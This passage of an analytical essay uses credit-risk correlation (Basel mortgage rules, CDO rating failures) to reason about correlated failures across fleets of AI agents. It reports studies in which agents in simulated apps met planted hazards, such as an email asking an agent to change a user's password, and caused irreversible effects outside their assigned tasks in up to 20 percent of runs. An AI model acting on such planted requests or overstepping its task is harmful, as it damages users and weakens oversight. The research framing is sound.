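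Most later studies still found 0.15 high, even with the crisis in their data. Ventura and Varotto (2023), in *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults*, used 25 million fixed-rate US mortgages issued between 1999 and 2017 and later sold to Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of home loans. They estimated each borrower's default probability in the long run and in the crisis, then calculated the correlation that would explain the difference. They describe 0.15 as a conservative upper bound, but found wide variation below it, mostly associated with credit scores and location. Geidosch, in *Asset correlation in residential mortgage-backed security reference portfolios*, used losses on mortgage securities, including some of the worst deals. Ventura and Varotto report that he also found surprisingly low correlations compared with the Basel value.

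These estimates depend heavily on how rare the crisis was. Suppose the default rate on a pool rises from its average of 1 percent to 4.6 percent in a crisis. The model implies a ρ of 0.15 if a crisis that bad comes once in 44 years, but only 0.05 if it comes once in 1,000 years. One crisis in the data is not enough to tell which frequency is right.

Short records are also likely to miss the worst values of the common factor. In *Mortgages*, a Bank of England working paper, Neumann (2018) corrected for small samples and for common factors that are not normally distributed, and found that 0.15 was appropriate for both British and American mortgages. This makes it hard to argue that 0.15 was obviously too low as an average for large, diversified lenders, so the stronger criticism is that the rules applied the average to every lender.

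### A fixed number and its costs

Gordy recounts that in 1999 the committee studied whether to base capital requirements on banks' internal models. It accepted that a good model could measure risk more accurately than a set of rules, but found that results were not comparable between banks and that there was too little data to check key parameters. For these reasons, it did not let banks choose ρ.

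Correlation is especially hard to check. Supervisors may spot an unrealistically low default probability after a few years of ordinary defaults, but a claim that ρ is low can look right until the first severe downturn. A bank also has a lot to gain from understating ρ. In the earlier example of a mortgage with p = 1 percent, lowering ρ from 0.15 to 0.05 cuts required capital from 2.5 to 0.9 percent.

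Prescribing ρ stops banks from arguing it down, but they can still choose loans for which the rule requires too little capital, as they did under the 1988 accord. Ventura and Varotto object that the flat 0.15 makes a bank with a well-diversified mortgage portfolio hold capital for correlation it does not have, while a concentrated bank holds too little, so the rule may encourage concentration. The committee knew that its formula ignored concentration. It set the capital charges for well-diversified banks and expected other banks to address the difference themselves, with supervisors intervening if they did not.

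It is unclear whether banks would have priced correlation properly without the rule. Ventura and Varotto tested whether lenders charged higher interest to borrowers whose risks resembled those already in their portfolios. Some did, and others charged such borrowers less. In the 2023 version of the study, Wells Fargo charged them more and Provident charged them less. A later version, *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults* (2024), found the opposite for both, so the results for individual banks look fragile.

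Under the rules, capital depends on loan quality only through p and LGD. In the Federal Reserve's examples, total capital ranges from about 0.24 percent for a borrower with excellent credit and a 30 percent down payment to about 5 percent for one with weak credit and a 5 percent down payment, even though both have the same ρ. Varying ρ with loan quality would have required knowing whether it rises or falls as quality improves, and the evidence conflicted. In the data that Calem and Follain compared, ρ fell slightly as default probability rose for the mortgage insurers, but increased with default probability in a model from the rating agency Fitch.

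A fixed ρ also stays the same when the mortgage market changes. If banks start making kinds of loans that were missing from the original data, or regional housing markets begin to move together, ρ stays at 0.15 until the committee and national regulators revise it. The accord required stress tests as a partial safeguard, but a bank still had to think of the right scenario to test.

### One correlation for AI fleets

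A regulator could prescribe a single ρ for AI fleets and require each operator to prepare for the 99.9th-percentile day. Operators could then no longer claim that their instances were nearly independent, a claim that would be even harder to check than the same claim from a bank. But the regulator would have little to calibrate ρ with, because there are no long supervisory records of AI losses. If it worked backwards from operators' own risk models, it would build those models' assumptions into the rule.

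Basel sets separate correlations for mortgages and credit cards. A regulator could similarly set separate correlations for AI instances that edit code and those that answer customers. However, a loan can stay classified as a mortgage for thirty years, while an operator can change an instance's task and permissions in an afternoon, so the regulator would have to classify instances by their current work.

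Shared components create the same difficulty as Gordy's second factor. For the earlier fleet of 10,000 instances, which averages one failure a day, the large-pool formula with ρ = 0.15 gives about 31 failures on the worst day in a thousand. If the operator runs half the fleet on a second model whose common factor is independent of the first, the figure falls to about 21. A fixed charge per instance would not fall after this change, or rise if the operator later moved every instance back to one model.

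The true benefit would probably be smaller, because different models can share weaknesses, as Chen's test of 67 language models suggests. They may also use the same search tool or payment software. A rule that defined fleets by model would not account for those connections.

The other condition is that every exposure be small. A single powerful instance, such as one that controls the payment system, violates it. Suppose that instance can cause $10 million of harm, while each of the other 9,999 can cause only $1,000. The formula applies the same rate per dollar to every instance, so it adds about $31,000 for the powerful one, but that instance's failure would cost the operator $10 million.

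Even a fleet of equal instances may be further from the ideal of an infinitely large pool than its size suggests, because the averaging depends on having enough failures as well as enough members. In Gordy's calculations at a 99.5 percent safety level, a pool of 200 A-rated loans, with a default probability of 0.06 percent, needed about twice as much capital as an infinitely large pool. For 200 loans with a default probability of 6.25 percent, the difference was only about 3 percent.

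If a regulator responded to this uncertainty by prescribing a very high ρ, the requirement could become weaker for rare failures. In the fleet of 10,000, the 99.9th-percentile figure rises from 31 failures at ρ = 0.15 to about 190 at 0.70, but drops to 64 at 0.90 and 8 at 0.95. At ρ = 1 it is zero, because the whole fleet fails on only one day in 10,000, too rarely to affect the 99.9th percentile. Gordy pointed out this weakness in 2002 and discussed expected shortfall, the average loss over all the days beyond the chosen percentile, as an alternative. At ρ = 1, expected shortfall is 1,000 failures.

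## What mortgage CDO ratings assumed and what happened

Rating agencies chose the correlations for mortgages that banks turned into securities, and they had much less data than the bank supervisors who set the correlation for mortgages that banks kept. The largest single category of losses in the crisis came from CDOs that held tranches of these securities.

### From mortgages to CDOs

Mortgage securities are tranches of a pool of home loans. To build a CDO from them, a bank gathered about a hundred middle tranches, often rated BBB, from different pools and sliced them again, mostly into AAA tranches. Bankers called the result an ABS CDO, after the asset-backed securities inside it. "Mortgage CDO" is a fair description because most of that collateral came from home loans by the mid-2000s.

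MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traces the design of mortgage CDOs to a 1999 deal at Prudential Securities. Bankers there had noticed that some lower-ranking mortgage tranches paid more interest than company debt with the same rating. A CDO could collect that interest, pay less to its own AAA investors, and leave the difference as profit. Demand grew after the downturn of 2000 to 2002, which hurt CDOs of company debt but barely affected mortgage securities. Issuance of mortgage CDOs rose from a little over $20 billion in 2001 to $308 billion in 2006.

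The underlying loans changed too. According to figures that Coval and colleagues cite, subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it accounted for 22 percent of all new US mortgages. By 2004, subprime securities commonly made up at least three-quarters of a mortgage CDO's collateral.

### How the second layer multiplies errors

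In the earlier example, a CDO holds the $6 mezzanine tranches of 40 loan pools, worth $240 in total. The issuer slices these tranches at 6 and 12 percent, the same points used for the pools. The CDO's middle slice loses nothing until the 40 tranches have together lost $14.40, equivalent to 2.4 complete tranche failures.

Coval and colleagues gave the loans within each pool a correlation of 0.20 and treated different pools as independent. Their default rates match the one-factor model only if 0.20 is the weight on the common factor, √ρ, so that the asset correlation ρ is 0.04. On that reading, their higher settings of 0.40 and 0.60 correspond to ρ = 0.16 and 0.36. The table shows how each change affected the ratings.

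| Tranche | Baseline (ρ = 0.04, p = 5%) | ρ = 0.16 | ρ = 0.36 | p = 7.5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan pool, mezzanine | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| Loan pool, senior | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ |
| CDO, middle slice | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | below the scale |
| CDO, senior slice | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the correlation ρ from 0.04 to 0.16 lowers the rating of a loan pool's mezzanine tranche by three grades and that of the CDO's mezzanine tranche by thirteen. If the default probability is 10 percent instead of 5, the CDO tranche's expected payoff falls by half.

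The bottom row looks reassuring only because the pools are independent, so that trouble in one says nothing about the other 39. Suppose instead that all 4,000 loans depend on one common factor, such as national house prices. The one-factor model then gives these chances of any loss over five years:

| Assumptions | CDO, middle slice | CDO, senior slice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pools, ρ = 0.04, p = 5% | almost zero | almost zero |
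| One factor for all pools, ρ = 0.04, p = 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| One factor for all pools, ρ = 0.16, p = 5% | 10% | 7% |
| One factor for all pools, ρ = 0.04, p = 7.5% | 13% | 7% |

Based on Fitch's record of company bonds, an AAA rating allows about a 0.1 percent chance of default over five years. In the second row, no single pool has changed, so each mezzanine tranche is as safe as before, but neither slice of the CDO still qualifies for AAA.

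In a pool of thousands of loans, whether a middle tranche fails depends almost entirely on the factor common to all the loans. The asset correlation between two such tranches from different pools is therefore close to the correlation between the pools' common factors. If both pools depend on the same national housing market, it is near 1, even when the correlation between individual loans is only 0.15 or 0.04. An operator running forty groups of AI instances on one model would face the same problem, even if each group had a reliable record.

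Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, compared a single loan with a senior tranche of a very large pool, each with roughly a 0.9 percent chance of default in a year. In the worst 2 percent of years, the loan's chance of default rises to about 8 percent and the tranche's to about 46 percent. A rating based on the average chance of default would be the same for both. Many AAA tranches can therefore fail in the same year even if each rating was accurate, which makes it harder to infer from the crisis how wrong the ratings were.

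### What the agencies assumed

At all three large agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities, and a separate group took those ratings as given and analysed mortgage CDOs much as it would have analysed CDOs of company bonds. MacKenzie, who based his account on documents and 87 interviews, calls the mortgage CDO an "epistemic orphan" because neither group's methods had been designed for it.

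The agencies used no explicit figure for the correlation between loans inside a mortgage pool. Specialists in mortgage securities had learned their work on government-backed loans, where the main worry was that borrowers would repay early. Analysts used a correlation figure only when rating CDOs, because they needed to estimate how strongly two mortgage securities moved together.

Standard & Poor's released its CDO Evaluator software in November 2001. For companies, the program used a correlation of 0.3 within an industry and zero between industries. It accounted for the state of the economy by raising every default probability, with the largest increases when a tranche was a candidate for AAA. An interviewee told MacKenzie that the agency chose 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to its older method. The agency had tried to estimate correlations from its own default records, but the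 records contained too few cases.

MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *'A device for being able to book P&L'* that the program then used the same correlation of 0.3 for two mortgage securities from the same sector, such as two subprime deals. They found that the agencies set correlations for asset-backed securities largely by judgement, and that these were about as high as those for companies. There was hardly any history to estimate them from.

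A correlation of 0.3 is cautious for two companies, well above the 0.12 to 0.24 in the Basel rules, but for two middle tranches of large subprime pools it implies that the pools' common factors are only loosely related, as if each pool had its own housing market. The assumed correlation has a large effect on the size of the AAA slice. For a CDO with many BBB securities, each with a 2 percent chance of default over five years and a total loss if it defaults, Vasicek's large-pool formula gives the share that defaults in the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, and the rest can be rated AAA.

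| Correlation between the securities | Share that defaults in the 1-in-1,000 outcome | Largest possible AAA slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

At 0.9 there is almost nothing to sell as AAA and no reason to build the CDO. The business depended on the low correlation.

The default probabilities came from the ratings of the mortgage securities, which depended on the mortgage groups' view of house prices. On a March 2007 conference call, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, Fitch told the investment firm First Pacific Advisors that the main drivers of its model were credit scores and steady growth in house prices. The firm asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period, and Fitch answered, "The models would break down completely." Fitch said that at 2 percent, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Subprime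 securities dated only from the 1990s, so their default records came almost entirely from years of rising prices.

### What happened to the AAA tranches

In Fitch's historical data, an AAA company bond had a 0.19 percent chance of default within ten years. Fitch's published limit on the chance of default for an AAA CDO tranche was 0.08 percent over seven years. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) followed 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 until the end of July 2009. The table compares their counts with those from Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

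| Securities | Period | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's-rated CDOs of asset-backed securities | during 2007 | 31% of all tranches, 14% of those first rated AAA |
| AAA tranches of CDOs of asset-backed securities | to July 2009 | 78.6% |
| AAA tranches of CDOs that held other CDOs | to July 2009 | 63.0% |
| AAA tranches of CDOs of company loans | to July 2009 | 30.0% |
| AAA US mortgage securities from 2005–07, rated by Standard & Poor's | to February 2009 | 27% by value ($660 billion) |
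| The same, with mortgage CDOs and similar vehicles included | to February 2009 | 35% by value ($1 trillion) |

Coval and colleagues report the Moody's figures for 2007, which cover only the beginning of the crisis. They add that 27 of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year fell to junk. Heitfield reports the Standard & Poor's figures.

Some of these tranches may have paid in full despite being downgraded, but many of the downgrades were severe. Among all 916 CDOs, 31.2 percent of the original AAA ratings had dropped to CC by July 2009 and 3.9 percent to D, the grade for default. In Fitch's records, a CC bond has a 77 percent chance of defaulting within ten years.

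The president of Standard & Poor's, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Because tranches tend to fail together, the ratings could in principle have been accurate and still been followed by many failures in a rare disaster. But if AAA tranches really had a 0.19 percent chance of failing in a decade, a decade in which 35 percent of them failed could occur at most about once in 1,800 years on average, and few people would consider a national fall in house prices that unlikely.

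Market prices fell even further than ratings. An index of 20 BBB securities backed by subprime loans from early 2007 fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents in August 2008. Part of the drop came from frightened buyers and a lack of trading, as Heitfield notes of AAA prices, so the fall overstates the expected losses. But if the securities were worth anything near 5 cents, a CDO full of them had very little left for its AAA investors.

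In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses in the crisis at $1.4 trillion. Mortgage CDOs accounted for $290 billion, more than any other category. The losses were concentrated in a few large firms: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

### Ratings above the model's own output

The rating agencies did not always follow their own models. Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's collateral data and model output for the 916 CDOs in their sample. On average, the model supported an AAA rating for at most 63.4 percent of a CDO, but 75.5 percent received that rating.

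This gap, 12.1 percentage points overall, was largest for the CDOs with the lowest model figures. In the lowest fifth, adjustments raised the AAA share from 42.6 to 69.4 percent, while the highest fifth had almost no adjustment. As a result, very different CDOs ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

Griffin and Tang found that features that could justify departing from an agency's model, such as an experienced manager, an insurance policy or a line of credit, accounted for almost none of the adjustment. CDOs with larger adjustments also went on to suffer more downgrades, even after allowing for the type of CDO and the year of issue. Fitch's own documents described ratings as the decision of a committee. If the committees had known something useful that the model left out, CDOs with larger adjustments should have had fewer downgrades.

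They also found that the agency departed from its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, just over 1 percent of the CDOs met the agency's published limit on default probability for AAA tranches. About 92 percent met only the limit for AA, two grades lower. Around 1 April 2007, the agency began applying the published limit to new CDOs but kept the looser one for old CDOs. The looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. Without either departure, the tranches sold as AAA would have averaged BBB and been worth about 20 percent less.

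These findings show that the agency did not follow its own method, but they can't explain why mortgage CDOs in particular collapsed. The average adjustment was 8.1 points for CDOs of asset-backed securities, the lowest of any type, and 16.0 points for CDOs of company loans. Yet the downgrade rate was 78.6 percent for CDOs of asset-backed securities and only 30.0 percent for CDOs of company loans. Griffin and Tang also took the agency's correlations and collateral ratings as given, so their estimate leaves out any errors in those inputs, which were probably the main reason mortgage CDOs collapsed.

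### Lending standards and fees

While the agencies were rating the securities, the loans behind them became riskier in ways that older default records did not reflect. Subprime borrowers borrowed more relative to the price of the house, more of them took out a second loan, and more lenders accepted little or no proof of income. Coval and colleagues add that many pools contained loans from the same regions and years, which made defaults more correlated, and that forced sales reduced what lenders recovered.

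Mortgage CDOs helped cause this decline. The investors who used to buy the middle tranches of subprime pools examined the loans closely, because those tranches took losses early. MacKenzie and Spears describe how CDOs outbid these buyers with money from investors who relied on the rating. Few people in the chain then had much reason to check the loans. A senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs told one of the two researchers that the firm had no correlation model of its own.

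Banks could also download the agencies' software and test a CDO before submitting it. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding collateral that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that investors see a high risk, so the search tended to select the securities whose risk the agencies had underestimated most. Errors that would have averaged out over a random sample of securities became systematic in the CDOs that banks built.

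The evidence that fees corrupted the ratings is less direct. Issuers paid for the ratings, and by 2006 structured products brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue. In an April 2007 email, an analyst at one agency wrote that the agency's model missed half of a deal's risk but that it would rate the deal anyway. But investigators at the US Securities and Exchange Commission searched more than two million emails and found only a few like this one. A committee of central banks had concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds, where issuers also pay.

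If issuers shopped around for the most lenient agency, tranches rated by only one agency should have done worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found suggestive evidence of this for mortgage CDOs. Griffin and Tang studied a longer period and more types of CDO, and found no such effect once they controlled for the year of issue. Fees may still have discouraged the agencies from looking for reasons to lower their ratings, but that is hard to test.

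### The defence of the copula

Much of the public blame fell on the mathematics. In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) argued that traders and banks had embraced Li's Gaussian copula, made a great deal of money with it and largely ignored warnings about its limitations.

MacKenzie and Spears dispute the idea that users of the Gaussian copula were naive. Before the crisis they interviewed eight quants, the mathematicians who build pricing models for banks and funds. Five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One said it didn't deserve to be called a model. A common complaint was that it needed a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool.

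Quants kept using the model because their organisations depended on it. Traders wanted to count the expected profit from a ten-year contract immediately because that year's bonus depended on it. Accountants allowed this only if a widely accepted model supported the valuation, and risk managers used the same model to check whether a position was safely hedged. A quant who used a better model would have appeared to be losing money for years. These pressures do not excuse the quants, but they suggest that knowing a model's faults does little to stop people from using it when their pay depends on it.

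The better defence is that the largest losses mostly occurred outside the trading desks that used Li's model. Those desks dealt mainly in company debt, and some lost around a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The losses that threatened whole banks were on the order of $20 billion to $50 billion. They came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments usually handled with little modelling of their own. An interviewee described these products as "either less quanted or not quanted at all".

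The agencies' models belonged to the same Gaussian family, but most covered a single period, as Vasicek's did. They estimated default probabilities from past defaults, whereas traders inferred them from current prices. Goldman Sachs was a partial exception among the banks because it used market prices to model mortgage CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may help explain why the bank began to leave the subprime market in late 2006, but lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

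They conclude that the copula mattered much less than the agencies' two-stage procedure, their use of default probabilities from good years, and their decision to treat mortgage securities like company bonds. This seems right about Li, but it slightly understates the model's role. Its single correlation parameter made it easy to treat mortgage securities like company bonds, because an analyst could enter the same 0.3 for both.

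### How much of the failure was a correlation error

With an assumed default probability of 2 percent and correlation of 0.3, the AAA slice of the CDO of BBB securities made up 67 percent of the total and had a 0.1 percent chance of loss. As a rough test, the table keeps the slice at that size and varies the true default probability and correlation.

| True default probability of each security | True correlation | Chance of loss on the AAA slice |
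|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 19% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 23% |

The wrong correlation alone makes the AAA rating false, since the true risk is more than twenty times the stated one. But if the 2 percent default probability is right, no correlation raises the chance of loss above about 2.2 percent, because at very high correlation the slice behaves much like a single BBB security. An error in the default probability can raise the chance of loss much higher, and once the probability reaches 20 percent, the correlation hardly matters.

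We cannot tell from a single crisis which row of the table was true. The AAA slices could have failed because a 1-in-45 event hit securities that were almost perfectly correlated, or because the securities had been likely to default from the start. The decline in lending standards and Fitch's dependence on rising house prices suggest that the assumed default probabilities were much too low. Most later studies found that the Basel correlation of 0.15 for individual mortgages was high enough, even with the crisis in their data. The agencies' clearest correlation error was therefore the correlation of 0.3 they assumed between securities, one layer above the loans.

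These two errors had different consequences. The correlation error accounts for who suffered the losses. It could have added to the number of bad loans only indirectly, through the demand that CDOs created for them, because correlation does not change the expected loss on a pool. With a realistic correlation, banks could have sold very little of a mortgage CDO as AAA. The same bad loans would still have cost the buyers of risky tranches most of their money, but they would have hurt far fewer investors who thought their money was safe.

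The distinction is less sharp when the error in the default probability is shared. The agencies made one assumption about house prices, and it was wrong for thousands of borrowers at once. This shared error acts as a common factor, and CDO models that treated default probabilities as known left it out. On this broader view, most of the failure was an error about joint default, although a better value for ρ would have corrected only part of it.

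## What failure correlation means for copies of one AI model

The rating agencies applied a correlation suited to pairs of companies to pairs of mortgage securities. A similar mix-up is easy with AI, because "correlated failure" can refer to three different quantities:

- Same-task correlation compares copies that receive the same input. An operator needs it when one copy checks or backs up another.
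- Same-day correlation compares copies that work on different inputs during the same period. It determines how much a fleet's failures vary from day to day.
- The shared-event failure rate is the share of copies that fail when one event, such as a faulty update, reaches all of them.

Two borrowers have different jobs, houses and debts, but they live through the same recession. Default correlation in a credit model therefore resembles same-day correlation between AI copies, and p(M) resembles the shared-event failure rate. Most AI experiments measure same-task correlation instead, probably because it is easy to give two copies the same test.

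### A numerical example

The fleet of 10,000 instances averages one failure a day, and its incident team can handle nine. Suppose that every copy of the model always fails on certain requests. In a test that gives two copies the same request, whenever one fails, the other will too.

The table shows three fleets that would all produce this test result. In the first, every instance receives unrelated requests. In the other two, nine-tenths of the failures still come from unrelated requests, and the rest come from a rare event.

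| Rare event | If one copy fails, chance that another fails on the same request | If one copy fails, chance that a given other copy fails on its own work that day | Ten or more failures in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | once in 25,000 years |
| One day in 1,000, the same bad request reaches 100 copies | 100% | about 1 in 900 | once in 2.7 years |
| One day in 100,000, a faulty update makes every copy fail | 100% | about 1 in 10 | once in 270 years |

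An analyst who took the 100 percent as the correlation between instances would expect the whole fleet to fail together about once in 27 years. That estimate is wrong for all three fleets. The incident team is almost never overloaded when requests are unrelated, but with the popular bad request it is overloaded ten times as often as the analyst expects, although only about 100 instances fail each time.

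The reason is easier to see in terms of variances. Let q be the chance that a copy fails on a particular task on a particular day. Two copies that work separately on the same task have the same q, so the covariance of their failures equals the variance of q, which has two parts:

covariance on the same task = average variance of q between tasks within a day + variance of the daily average of q

Copies with unrelated tasks have only the day in common:

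covariance on different tasks = variance of the daily average of q

Dividing either covariance by p(1 − p) gives a default correlation. The daily average of q corresponds to p(M) in Vasicek's model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same general rule to panels of AI reviewers to separate the effect of a common cause from any other dependence.

An experiment that finishes within a few hours effectively holds the day fixed, so it measures only the variance between tasks. That variance disappears when copies have unrelated tasks. The result can't serve as an upper limit for the fleet, because it leaves out everything that makes some days worse than others.

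### Two agents on the same mission

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the source of the earlier backup-agent example, is an experiment of this type. Its main part consists of 18,000 missions, which are retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The authors registered the hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis for this part before they saw any results. Ordinary program code scored the answers, so no AI judge could add correlated errors.

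In each mission, one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent's model | Second agent's failure rate | Both failed, among missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
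| Mistral Small (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.5% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.5% | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. Using different models substantially reduced this overlap, as it did in two other arrangements where the agents worked side by side.

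Measured by the odds ratio, the difference between the two vendors was small enough to be due to chance. The odds ratio compares the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed with the odds when the first has succeeded, and it does not automatically change with the failure rates. Changing the vendor appears to have made matters worse in the overlap column because Ministral had a higher failure rate. It failed alone on 757 missions, and each of these lowers the overlap.

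*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* predicted that switching to another vendor's model would reduce correlation more than switching models within one vendor, but it reports that this prediction failed. This is weak evidence that vendors don't matter, because the test used only one alternative model from each vendor, and the results are also compatible with an odds ratio about 1.7 times as high within one vendor as between two. The evidence that changing the model helps is stronger, but both replacements also differed from Mistral Small in ability, and the experiment could not separate the effect of ability from the effect of changing the model.

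Large models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps that contained planted hazards. In one task, the user has chosen a new password and an acquaintance emails the agent to ask for a different one. With all the hazards present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 70.5 percent of its attempts. If those failures were independent, all four attempts at a task would fail about 25 percent of the time, but all four failed on 56 percent of the tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the expected figure is about 9 percent and the observed figure is about 39 percent. Some tasks were harder than others, and that is enough to make a second copy of a model a poor backup, because it tends to fail on the same tasks as the first.

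### Different models, similar mistakes

If copies of one model make poor backups, an operator may turn to different models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this approach in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers each independently wrote a version of the same missile-interception program. The programmers' errors coincided far more often than they would have by chance.

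The new study tried 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language once each. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening, and Ron and colleagues ran these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The excess is larger within a single language. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, failures coincided on 419 inputs, compared with about five if failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is lower for all 48 programs, partly because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 115 expected.

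Many of the errors came from the same geometry problem. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Several programs, written by different models and in different languages, instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

Diversity still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Much of this gain came from outvoting the one very poor program. Voting could not remove the shared geometry mistake when two members of a group had it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

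A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

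These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If each model is wrong on 20 percent of questions, both could be wrong on 4 percent of questions, as independence would imply, or on the same 20 percent. In either case, they could agree on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. Chen's test of 67 models counted joint failures directly.

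Agreement on a wrong answer matters most when one model checks another or several models vote. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises operators to treat unanimity among AI agents in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign, because shared errors look like confirmation.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed slightly more than others, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. This small difference is consistent with the lack of a clear vendor effect in the mission experiment.

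### From missions to a fleet

The mission records also roughly indicate how copies behave on different tasks. For each agent in each part of the experiment, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calculated the correlation between failures on successive missions. The largest of the 19 results was 0.055 in absolute value, whereas the correlation between two copies on the same mission was 0.92. Even for the agents in this experiment, 0.92 would therefore be the wrong figure to use in a model of a fleet whose copies work on different tasks.

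Even a same-day correlation of 0.055 would matter, because at a failure rate of 38 percent it would make the daily share of failures vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however large the fleet. But 0.055 is the most extreme of 19 estimates, and chance alone could produce a value of this size in the smaller runs. The entire campaign also took about four hours on one day, so it can't show how much failure rates vary between days.

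Stronger models fail less often, which also changes how much their failures overlap. In one additional run, the first agent was xAI's Grok 4.5, which failed on 1.7 percent of missions. Both agents failed on only 29 percent of the missions where at least one failed, although their failures were still strongly associated. The headline figure of 90 percent comes from a small model that failed more than a third of its missions, so it shouldn't be applied to models that rarely fail.

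The planted hazards provide the closest evidence on shared events. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5 percent without hazards to 31.3 percent with all of them. If similar hazards reached an entire fleet of GPT-5.6 Sol instances on one day, the fleet's failure rate might rise from 7.5 to 70.5 percent. In credit terms, these failure rates are the values of p(M) on an ordinary day and a very bad day.

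To calculate a correlation, the operator would also need to know how often such days occur. With these failure rates, the same-day correlation is about 0.05 if the bad day comes once in 100 days and 0.006 if it comes once in 1,000. Lia and Dipta planted the hazards, so their results don't show how often such days occur. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell only from 90.8 to 72.5 percent, so an event that disables one model's fleet may leave most of another's working.

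Most of the failures in these studies were ordinary errors, such as a wrong total or a faulty calculation, and we do not know whether destructive acts would be equally correlated. The hazard experiment is more relevant to destructive acts because it also counted irreversible effects outside the assigned task. Such effects occurred in 1.5 percent of runs without hazards and 20 percent of runs with all the hazards. But the apps and their users were simulated, and because the figures are averages over models, they do not measure how often copies of one model cause such harm together.

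Much of this evidence also comes from preprints. The study by Kim and colleagues is an exception, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, but it covers different models answering test questions, which is less like a working fleet.

### Why more data can make a bound worse

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that if an operator fits a credit model of the wrong form to its records, collecting more records will not help settle these questions.

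In its example, each of three agents succeeds on 60 percent of missions, and both agents in any pair succeed on 46.5 percent. A Gaussian copula fitted to these figures implies that all three succeed on 39.2 percent of missions and all three fail on 20.4 percent.

The same figures also exactly fit a pattern in which the agents fail either alone or all together, never in twos. In that pattern, all three succeed on only 33.0 percent of missions and all three fail on 26.5 percent. No one could tell the two patterns apart using only records of single agents and pairs.

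Suppose this second pattern is the true one, and an analyst uses the Gaussian copula to estimate the chance that all three agents succeed. The analyst then subtracts a margin for sampling error to get a 95 percent lower confidence bound. As the number of missions n grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the estimate settles at 39.2 percent, which is 6.2 percentage points above the true value. Once the margin is smaller than that gap, the bound will usually be above the true value too.

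The general theorem covers any fitted model that is too optimistic in this way. The chance that its lower bound is correct tends to zero as the data grow. Simulations with 200 data sets for each sample size gave these results:

| Missions in each data set | Bound correct when the copula is wrong | Bound correct when the copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
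| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

This example illustrates a familiar statistical problem. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for a wrong model. The example is troubling because the two patterns look identical in the analyst's data.

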